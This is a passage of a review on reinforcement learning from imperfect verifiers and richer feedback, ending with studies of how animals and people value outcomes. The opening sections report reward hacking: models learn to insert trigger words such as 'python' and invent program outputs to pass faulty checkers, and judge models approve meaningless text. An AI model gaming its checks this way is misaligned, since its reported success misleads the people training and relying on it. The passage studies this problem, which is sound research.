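Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error by building specific faults into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier had no faults, both models improved from about 20% of answers correct to about 90%.

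| Fault in the verifier | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops rising early |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
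| Accepts anything that contains "python" | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% after training with the correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault, and 0.6% with the "python" fault, far below the models' starting accuracy.

The difference comes from what the models do when they produce each word. A model that learned to start with "Certainly!" then solved the problem as usual. One that learned to mention Python wrote something like a program and then made up its output. In one example, it gave about −33.05 for a sum equal to 79.637.

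GRPO cannot prevent this. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a sum. One is correct, one is wrong but contains "python", and two are wrong without it. The first two pass and each gets an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the invented output as strongly as the correct answer. Early in training, attempts containing "python" always pass, while the others pass only about a fifth of the time, so the word becomes more common. Once every attempt contains it, all the rewards are equal and no longer favour correct answers.

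To predict which words or phrases will harm training, Egashira and colleagues calculate each one's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the attempts containing it. If a phrase is common at the start and has a negative conditional advantage because it goes with wrong answers, the model tends to collapse. If a common phrase goes with right answers, accuracy merely stops rising too early. Rare phrases that go with wrong answers usually disappear before they do any harm.

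Rewarding the same word can therefore help one model and ruin another. Shao and colleagues had also tested their explanation by rewarding answers simply for containing "python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B was soon writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and its MATH-500 score rose because its answers with code were already more often correct. So neither the reward rule nor the resulting behaviour is enough to predict the effect on the intended goal.

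Error rates measured before training don't predict the outcome of training either. One of the faulty verifiers accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side. When Egashira and colleagues restricted this range to one side, the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low. In contrast, the verifier that rejected English answers accepted almost no correct answers at first, so $J$ was close to 0, but both models still learned. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the program used to detect the language.

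### How often real verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes error rates for several kinds of verifier on mathematics. The values of $J$ follow from the rates:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for comparing answers, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

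Programs that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. For example, they may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different numbers. Four common set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same list of equivalent answers, so changing the settings can matter as much as changing the method. In general science, where answers take more varied forms, such programs accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

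Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. In MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected, though inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks from real software, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be incorrect but still passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote new tests to fix such gaps, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

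Proof checkers are the strictest verifiers, but they check only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof is a false positive.

Language models that act as judges tend to approve responses they should reject, and some of these errors are easy to trigger. Some judges approve a response that is just a single colon. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters approved meaningless symbols and stock openings 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0% of the time. In one training run with a judge of this kind, 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

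By contrast, the gaps in MBPP's tests did little damage. They inflated the training reward by about 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on separate problems, and wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to produce such programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on a verifier's error rate than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

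The evidence for this conclusion is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and the contamination that Wu and colleagues found casts doubt on some of those studies' results. A verifier's error rate can also change as the model it checks improves. One verifier that doesn't use reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers, but only 17% of a strong model's.

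An occasional check by a better verifier helps, but how often it is needed depends on the fault. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier every tenth step, the models that would have stopped improving early mostly recovered. The "python" fault still led to collapse, and preventing it required a perfect check every second step. Even then, the faulty verifier kept accepting almost everything, because in most cases the models kept the trigger while also learning to solve the problem correctly.

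## Experiments that use the environment's fuller response: errors, state changes and text

A pass or fail signal leaves out most of what the environment could report, such as the error message from a crashed program. In 2026, several groups tried to train on this feedback too. The extra detail could help a learner work out which step went wrong or what the designer wanted, and an experiment can show one of these benefits without showing the other.

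### Rescoring an attempt with the error message in view

In January 2026 Hübotter and colleagues introduced *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization*, or SDPO. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each next token. In SDPO the teacher is the student itself, after it has seen the feedback. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a program for a problem.
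2. The environment runs the program and returns a message, such as the one about a division by zero on line 73.
3. The same model gets the problem and the message, and goes through its original program again. It writes nothing new. At each position it only computes how likely it would now be to write each possible next token.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the message, towards these new ones.

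If $x$ is the problem, $f$ the message and $y_{<t}$ the program so far, the advantage of writing token $y$ next is

$$A_t(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the model gives the token that starts the division that crashes the program a probability of 0.6 before seeing the error message and 0.15 after. The token's advantage is $\log(0.15/0.6)$, or about −1.4. If the token that would start a check for zero rises from 0.05 to 0.4, its advantage is about +2.1. On lines unrelated to the crash, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the advantage is close to 0. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage.

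Implicit process rewards use a similar ratio, but there the difference between the two models comes from training on many outcomes, whereas in SDPO it comes from one message in the prompt. When the environment returns only a pass or fail, the teacher's prompt instead includes one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question.

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

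Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the token advantages into one number per program, so that every token got equal credit, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. So the feedback both gave a better score for the whole attempt and showed where in the attempt the trouble was. Seeing a successful attempt helped the teacher more than seeing the environment's output, and seeing both helped most. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only the environment's output, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both.

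On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, the results were mixed. These are the best accuracies within five hours of training, using the better of two versions of GRPO:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
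| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO also performed worse than GRPO on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. SDPO relies on the model's ability to identify its own mistakes after reading the feedback, and weak models are bad at this.

### Practised problems and new ones

The 48.8% is less impressive than it looks. The model practised on all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests, and then took the full set of tests on the same problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment but kept half of the problems out of training. After 200 steps, accuracy on the new problems had changed by:

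| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo3-7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

On the practised problems, SDPO improved Qwen3-8B by 18.4 points even on tests it hadn't trained with, so the model had learned programs that worked, but only for those problems. With the Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO on the practised problems too after about 160 steps, while the original comparison had stopped at 80. SDPO's gains in science were also narrow. Training on chemistry with SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 77.7% in chemistry, compared with 68.9% for GRPO, but lowered its average accuracy in the other four areas by 16.6 points. GRPO raised that average by 1.6 points.

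One likely reason is that the teacher has information the student never gets. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes how the student can copy such a teacher only up to a point, and then starts to memorise which hidden information belongs to which question. For example, a teacher that has just read a working program can predict it almost token by token, and the student learns to produce that program for that problem.

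A teacher that is given the answer also hesitates less, which Hübotter and colleagues counted as a benefit. In one chemistry example, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model repeated itself for 5,549 tokens and answered incorrectly. But *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO suppresses words such as "wait" and "hmm", which models use when correcting themselves. In mathematics, SDPO training reduced the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which had no chat training, to 0 within 20 steps.

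*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, rates full reference solutions as harmful for models that reason at length, and execution feedback as helpful. The review came out two months before Adhinarta and colleagues' result, and its rating of execution feedback refers to SDPO. It also describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copied the correct steps of the student's reasoning word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This worked better than a reference solution by about 5 points. Such a critique differs from the student's attempt only where the attempt went wrong, so the student has little else to copy.

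SDPO's results on very hard problems are less open to this objection, because the aim there was to solve one particular problem. Hübotter and colleagues took nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts, and trained a copy of the model on each. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated guessing. SDPO could learn from every failure before the first success, which training on verdicts alone couldn't do.

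### When a better teacher makes the student worse

The feedback might be good and the teacher might really be better than the student, and training could still go wrong. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved this in June 2026 for SDPO and a family of related methods. Their simplest case has three possible actions. With numbers added for illustration, it might look like this:

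| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Student after one small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | 13.6% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 39.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 40% | 49% | 47.3% |
| **Average reward** | | **0.35** | **0.505** | **0.33** |

This step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to the power 0.1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The teacher almost never picks the mediocre action, so the step reduces that action's probability by the largest factor. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, which the student already chose often, and the average reward falls.

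A student that matched this teacher exactly would have an average reward of 0.505. But in SDPO the teacher is a version of the student and changes with it, so there may be no fixed target. Agrawal and colleagues' own method, DistIL, moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher. Moving one tenth of the way would give probabilities of 14%, 45.1% and 40.9%, and an average reward of about 0.37.

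The other failure is in credit assignment. SDPO compares student and teacher one token at a time and treats the text before each token as given. Suppose the formula chosen on line 5 of a program makes a division by zero on line 73 unavoidable for some inputs. If the teacher differs from the student at line 5, the update corrects the formula. If it differs only at line 73, the student learns to write a different line 73 and gets no signal about line 5. The proof uses a two-step task in which this kind of update stays at an average reward of 1/3, while an update that counts later disagreements against earlier choices reaches 2/5. DistIL includes a term that does this.

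On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of the problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. This comparison followed SDPO's set-up, so it too is weak evidence about performance on new problems. A mathematics test is more informative. Its training set was 738 problems so hard that a smaller Qwen model had failed all 512 attempts at each, and the teacher saw the correct solutions. GRPO learned nothing because it had no successes to learn from. DistIL improved both models' results on separate competition problems, and in one competition it led the next-best method by 3.8 points with the smaller model.

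### Critiques from a larger model

When a task doesn't produce error messages, a person or another model can explain in words what is wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer a question, get a critique from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, and try again. They aimed to improve the model's first attempt, since most users won't supply a critique.

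They tested two methods. The first trains the model to produce its revised answer when it sees only the question. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the *first* attempts. If one of eight first attempts was right and all eight revisions are, each revision gets an advantage of 0.875. GRPO would compare the revisions with each other and give each an advantage of 0, so the better the critiques worked, the less the model would learn from them. The second method trains the model to predict the critique, which gives it text to learn from even when an attempt fails.

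| Task (first attempts only) | Before training | GRPO | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Simply training with GRPO on both attempts, with the critique in between, gave 35.2% on the logic puzzles. The model learned to use a critique but not to solve the puzzles without one.

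Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. This clearly lowered accuracy for the method that trains on revisions, so the content of the critiques mattered as well as the second try. But the critic was almost thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may have come from the critic's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles, which a plain error message wouldn't contain. The gains were also much smaller in mathematics than on puzzles.

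### Scoring steps by the environment's replies

An agent that acts over many steps gets a reply after each one. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a useless command gets the reply "Nothing happens", while a successful one gets something like "You open the fridge". Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, turned these replies into step scores without training a reward model. A step gets $c = -1$ if the reply contains a phrase from a list of bad signs, $+1$ if it contains one from a list of good signs, and 0 otherwise. A second score, $h$, looks at the last few replies. It is −1 if all of them were bad, −0.5 if none was good, and 0 otherwise. The method then multiplies the step's usual return by

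$$w = 1 + \lambda(\alpha c + \beta h)$$

and keeps $w$ between a fixed minimum and maximum. With the settings that did best when the researchers varied them one at a time ($\lambda = 0.4$, $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 0.8$), opening the fridge multiplies the return by 1.6 and a command that does nothing multiplies it by 0.4. A long enough run of useless commands brings $w$ down to the minimum of 0.2 or 0.3.

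With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 95.3%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the purchases matched the instructions slightly better than with any rival method, but one rival completed more of the tasks (78.7% against 75.9%). The evidence that the replies themselves helped is weak. On ALFWorld, using only $c$ gave 91.0% and using only $h$ gave 91.4%, both slightly below the 92.0% reached with neither score. The results table also lists identical figures for the underlying method with the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models, so the comparison for at least one of them is doubtful.

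If only success earns a reward, the formula also gives useful steps in a failed episode no more credit than useless ones, because multiplying a return of 0 by 1.6 still gives 0. This was one of the problems that Huo and colleagues set out to solve.

A visible change need not be progress either. Opening or closing something counts as a good sign whatever the task. Suppose an agent that has to put a clean plate in the cupboard opens the fridge on the way and closes it again. Both steps get the top score, although together they leave the kitchen unchanged. They also keep $h$ at 0, because the recent replies now include good ones. Potential shaping would have given the two steps almost no net reward. Conversely, an agent that looks for a plate in an empty drawer has made no visible progress, but it now knows one place where the plate isn't. Huo and colleagues leave such exploratory steps to future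 work.

### Which differences matter

A list of phrases has to come from someone who knows the environment. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes a method that needs no such list. The agent compares the state before and after an action, treats every difference as possible feedback, and repeats or varies the action to see which differences it causes. In a small simulation, an agent that could switch factors on and off needed an average of 2.95 language-model queries to find the cause of a given result, compared with 5.29 for an agent that waited for random changes.

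This is a sensible way to find causes, but the experimenter had told the agent which result to explain, and a robot clearing a kitchen table has no such instruction. When it finishes, the plates have moved, the dishwasher is running, the battery is lower, and a wedding ring that was on the table is in the bin. The robot could confirm by experiment that it caused all of these differences, but that wouldn't show that the ring matters most. In a photo of the table, the missing ring would be one of the smallest changes. Su acknowledges that not all differences are meaningful, and gives each one a score based on sensor readings, past statistics or a language model's judgement. Data can show how large or rare a difference is, but how much it matters has to come from somewhere else, such as a person's wishes or, for an animal, the needs of its body.

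Treating all differences as bad doesn't work either. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) tested a robot that was penalized for any departure from the room's starting state. The room contained a toy train running round a track, and the robot broke the train at once because a broken train stays in the same place.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

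Shah and colleagues instead looked for the missing values in the state of the environment. People have already been living in a home when a robot arrives, so the state of the home partly reflects what they want. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

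To make this precise, the robot needs a model of how Alice acts. Shah and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when less is at stake for her. For each possible set of preferences $\theta$, the robot works out how likely Alice was to leave the room in the state $s_0$ that it now observes, by adding up all the histories that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

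It then picks the $\theta$ that makes this probability highest. Suppose, to simplify, that Alice either cares about the vase or doesn't, and that the robot starts out thinking both equally likely. On each walk through the room, a careless Alice breaks the vase half the time and a careful one breaks it 5% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the robot observes | Probability if she cares | Probability if she doesn't | Robot's belief that she cares |
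|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is intact after one walk | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% |
| The vase is intact after five walks | 0.77 | 0.03 | 96% |
| A vase that she never walks near is intact | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A carpet that doesn't show footprints looks clean | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The robot never sees Alice walk. The vase is informative because breaking it can't be undone, so one look at it shows whether she broke it on any of the five walks. The carpet in the last row looks the same whether or not she steps on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, in which a carpet is so pristine that people must have been avoiding it, and a robot can infer that it should keep off too.

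In the simulated room, the robot combined Alice's instruction with the preferences it had inferred and walked round the vase. It gave no value to the toy train's position, because this didn't help to explain the state of the room. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run and didn't mind using up batteries, so it put in the second one when needed. Methods that penalise change treated using a battery as damage.

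The third row of the table shows a failure of the method. When the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase.

All of this depends on the robot's model of Alice being right. If the robot assumes that she has been active for 100 time steps when she has only just arrived, it will take the two apples in her basket as a sign that she doesn't much like picking apples. The experiments used small grids, hand-chosen features and a robot that knew the effects of every action. A robot also wouldn't learn in this way to protect states that people value but didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air.

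The same behaviour fits many combinations of wishes and ways of acting on them. Alice may value the vase, or she may dislike it and walk round it out of habit. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, and nobody has found a simple way to get from what people do to what they want. So the robot can't learn the model of Alice from the room alone, and somebody has to supply at least part of it.

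### Better credit, or a better idea of the goal?

Error messages mostly improve credit assignment. A division-by-zero error shows where the program broke, but it adds nothing about the goal, since it was already clear that the program shouldn't crash. Even the benefit to credit assignment is less secure than the first SDPO results suggested, because a learner can use the detail to memorise particular solutions. Some messages do contain part of the goal. A learner can infer something about what the program is for from a failed test that lists the expected output, but not from "failed" alone. If the listed output is wrong, though, the extra detail leads the learner to the wrong program faster.

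A critique can help the learner work out both its goal and which of its steps succeeded, since a critic who writes "you left a vase on the table, and that's fine" corrects the verdict as well as explaining it. The intact vase in Alice's room is almost entirely evidence about the goal, and doesn't help the robot work out which of its own steps succeeded. In each case where the fuller response revealed something about what people want, a person's choices had shaped that response, and the learner had some idea of how. Without that, a learner with a complete record of every object that moved in an evening could still learn only what caused the "success".

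## Studies of how people and animals value outcomes

Psychologists study how outcomes get their value by keeping the outcome fixed and changing the learner's needs, goals or beliefs. For example, if a rat works for a food pellet before a meal but not after, the difference must lie in the rat, because the pellet is the same.

### When a food loses its value

The classic design is *outcome devaluation*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and to pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenter lets the rat eat pellets until it wants no more, then puts it back with the lever and the chain, neither of which now delivers anything.

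Because no pellets arrive, the rat can't discover from their taste that pressing is no longer worthwhile, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier. If the earlier rewards only strengthened the pressing, which psychologists call a *habit*, the rat should press as much as before, because nothing has weakened the habit. If it learned that pressing brings pellets, its behaviour is *goal-directed*, and it should press less now that it has had enough of them. The chain provides a comparison, since a full rat may be less active in general.

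After moderate training, rats press less for food they have just eaten, but longer training can change this. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams put rats off their pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Rats that had earned 100 pellets then pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food. A record of presses and pellets would not have shown which kind of learning had taken place. The same effect is hard to produce in people, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory through extra training. *Can the Brain Strategically Go on Automatic Pilot?* tested whether people could form habits more quickly by making if-then plans for how to respond. The plans made them faster and more accurate early on, but people still adjusted when the value of the outcomes changed.

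A change in need is not always enough to change a rat's behaviour. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned one action for pellets and another for liquid sugar. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead of hungry, the rats worked harder for the liquid only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry didn't slow down when they were no longer hungry until they had eaten the food in that state. Feeding a rat pellets until it is full gives it this experience. So the rat acts on what it has learned about the food's value, which can be out of date.

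### Reward as a step towards a set point

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), reward follows from the needs of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, has a current level $h_i$ and an ideal level $h_i^*$, its *set point*. The *drive* $D$ measures how far the body is from all its set points:

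$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The reward for an outcome that changes the levels by $k$ is the reduction in drive:

$$r = D(h) - D(h+k)$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ set how steeply drive rises, and the theory fits animal behaviour best when $n > m > 1$. With $n = 4$, $m = 2$ and a single need, the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. Suppose an animal's set point for water is 10 units and a drink adds 2:

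| Water before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | +20 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 12 | 4 | 16 | −12 |

A meter that recorded only the gain would show +2 in every row. Here the set point and the drive function determine how much each level of water is worth, whereas the worth of each level of charge in the kitchen robot's battery was unknown.

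The reward for meeting one need also depends on the animal's other needs. An animal that is 3 units short of food and has enough water gets a reward of 8 from 2 units of food. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same food gives a reward of only 1.1, because the drive falls only from about 37.1 to 36.0. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way, such as hunger reducing sexual behaviour. The formula also gives a safe option a higher value than a risky one with the same average gain. At a water level of 4, a certain gain of 2 gives a reward of 20, while a coin flip between gains of 0 and 4 gives an average reward of 16.

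They prove that an animal which maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points. Potential shaping gives a short explanation. If $D$ is the drive before a step and $D'$ the drive after it, the reward splits into two parts:

$$D - D' = (D - \gamma D') - (1-\gamma)D'$$

The first part is potential shaping with a potential of $-D$, so its total depends only on where the animal starts. The second part penalizes whatever drive remains after the step. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), this penalty disappears. An animal could then come close to dying of thirst without reducing its total reward, provided it drank enough in the end. This is why Keramati and Gutkin argue that discounting is necessary for keeping the body stable.

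The body takes time to absorb water, but a reward has to come quickly to be useful for learning. The theory therefore assumes that the animal estimates the benefit from taste and smell. In an older experiment that supports this, thirsty animals could peck a key that delivered water either to the mouth or, through a tube, directly to the stomach. Animals that got water in the mouth began to use the key regularly, then slowed down as their thirst went away. Animals that got it in the stomach never used the key regularly, although the water would have helped them just as much. Yet the point at which animals stopped taking water depended on the total amount they had received, by either route.

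Animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. Taste is thus an outcome signal that usually indicates nourishment but gives a false positive for saccharin.

Keramati and Gutkin chose the shape of the drive function to match known behaviour, so the match is weak evidence for that shape. Later work has applied the theory to new cases. For example, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies it to the brain's response to salt. But bodily needs do not obviously explain why someone would struggle with a crossword.

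### Pictures and zeros as rewards

People also value outcomes that satisfy no need. According to *On the origin of the reward function*, a 2025 review, a neutral outcome can become worth pursuing because it accompanies something like food, or because people see others pursue it. Verbal instruction may also make an outcome worth pursuing, and several experiments have tested this.

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) scanned people's brains while they learned from abstract images they had never seen before. The images worked as rewards and produced reward-like signals in regions that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards.

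Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, measured how well such images work. In each block of trials, participants learned which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct key earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, the feedback was one of two abstract patterns, and participants found out just before each attempt which pattern was the goal. Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *When 0 is good*, told participants in half of the blocks that "+0" was the goal, so the same message meant success in some blocks and failure in others.

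| Goal outcome | Participants | Correct choices | Correct choices when the goal was "+1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new pattern on every trial | 90 | 65% | 79% |
| The same pattern throughout | 93 | 76% | 79% |
| "+0", with two pictures to learn | 90 | 83% | 90% |
| "+0", with six pictures to learn | the same 90 | 71% | 75% |

Guessing would give 33%, so people learned well from every kind of feedback. This fits the view that reward is the learner's own judgement of what happened. But that judgement takes effort, and points always worked better.

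A likely explanation for the difference is that holding a goal in mind uses some of the short-term memory that people need for learning the keys. Failure to recognise the goal explains little of the difference, since participants also had to press a separate key to "collect" each goal outcome and rarely made a mistake. When the goal pattern stayed the same, the gap shrank from 14 points to 3. Participants in that version also came to like the goal pattern more than the other one, though they had no preference at the start.

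Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, asked what makes a goal easier to use. In one experiment with 54 participants, learning got steadily worse as the number of goal patterns in a block rose from one to four, although only one mattered on each trial. In another, 51 participants saw eight shapes as feedback, four of them goals. In some blocks a single feature identified all the goals, for example when every filled shape was a goal, while in others people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned which keys to press better when one feature was enough, although the number of goals and how often each appeared were the same in both kinds of block.

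The proposed explanation is that people replace a list of goal outcomes with a simple rule, which they can then apply almost automatically. Molinaro and Collins compare this with "value capture", a term from philosophy for adopting a simple measure in place of the richer values it was meant to represent. In the experiment, the rule was always right, so nobody lost anything by using it. Future work could test whether people also form such rules when the rules distort the goal.

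### A payoff and its alternatives

Even when an outcome is given as a number, how much people value it depends on what else was available. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) had 50 people learn about two sets of three symbols, which gave about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. Sometimes all three symbols were available and sometimes only two. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared with only the 14-point symbol, so it was the better choice. In the second set, it often appeared with only the 86-point symbol, so it was the worse choice.

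When people later had to choose between the two middle symbols, they picked the one from the first set 76% of the time. They also estimated its payoff at 56 points and the other's at 39. Both actually gave 50 points, and people had seen the payoff of every available symbol after each choice. A second sample of 55 people showed the same preference.

To explain this, the study adds a bonus for reaching one's goal. If $r$ is the payoff and $g$ is 1 when the option was the best available and 0 otherwise, the experienced reward is

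$$\omega g + (1-\omega) r$$

where $\omega$ is the weight on reaching the goal. Suppose the two parts count equally and 50 points correspond to $r = 0.5$. The first middle symbol was the best option in half of the trials where it appeared, so its average value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second was never the best and averages only 0.25. A rival theory says that people rescale payoffs between the lowest and highest in the set. It predicts no preference here, since both middle symbols sit halfway. It could still explain the result if people treated each pair as a separate set, and it fitted one of the older data sets slightly better.

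The older data show that this way of valuing outcomes can lead people to choose worse options. In an experiment by Bavard and colleagues with 800 participants, one option gave 10 points a quarter of the time (2.5 on average) and another gave 1 point three quarters of the time (0.75 on average). But the 10-point option had been the worse one in its original pair, and the 1-point option had been the better one in its own. When people later chose between them, they picked the 10-point option only 42% of the time. Anyone who inferred from these choices how much people value points would get the order wrong.

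### Food that comes anyway

Learners can also make errors of credit assignment, in which they mistake what caused an outcome. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave eight hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six developed distinctive routines. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum. Skinner proposed that food happened to arrive during some movement and strengthened it, so the bird made that movement more often and the next delivery was more likely to coincide with it.

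John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag re-examined this in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), observing the birds much more closely between feedings. Soon after food, the pigeons did various things, such as turning or walking along a wall. As the next delivery approached, most of them pecked. Skinner's account predicts that each bird will settle on a movement of its own, depending on what it was doing when food arrived. It also has trouble explaining how the pecking began, because early in the experiment the birds often had their heads in the feeder opening when food came, and pecking later replaced this behaviour.

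Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the birds had learned when to expect food, and that pecking is what pigeons tend to do when they expect it. This explains the shared pattern more convincingly, though coincidences may still have shaped some of the routines Skinner saw. It also means that a pigeon that pecks before every meal may not have learned that pecking produces food.

### Learning less from failure

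Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach tested whether people make full use of failures in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). Participants answered questions with two possible answers, and then found out whether they were right or wrong. With only two options, "wrong" identifies the correct answer just as surely as "right" does. (With three options it wouldn't, because a failure would still leave two possibilities. Someone who learned less from failures than from successes in the three-key experiments would not necessarily be making a mistake.)

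In five studies with a total of 1,674 participants, people told they were wrong did worse on a later test than people told they were right, even when they could earn money for learning. Those told they were wrong also remembered fewer of their own answers. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that failure threatens people's self-image, which leads them to stop paying attention. In support of this, participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes.

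A person who hears "wrong" also has to take the extra step of working out that the other answer is correct. *Failure to learn from failure is mitigated by loss-framing and corrective feedback* (2022) replicated the effect but found it weaker when the feedback gave the correct answer. Research on memory even finds that once people see the right answer, they are especially likely to correct errors they had felt sure about. So the 2019 result is good evidence that people can neglect information in a bare "wrong", but not that failure generally teaches less than success.

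### Goals and which outcomes count as the same

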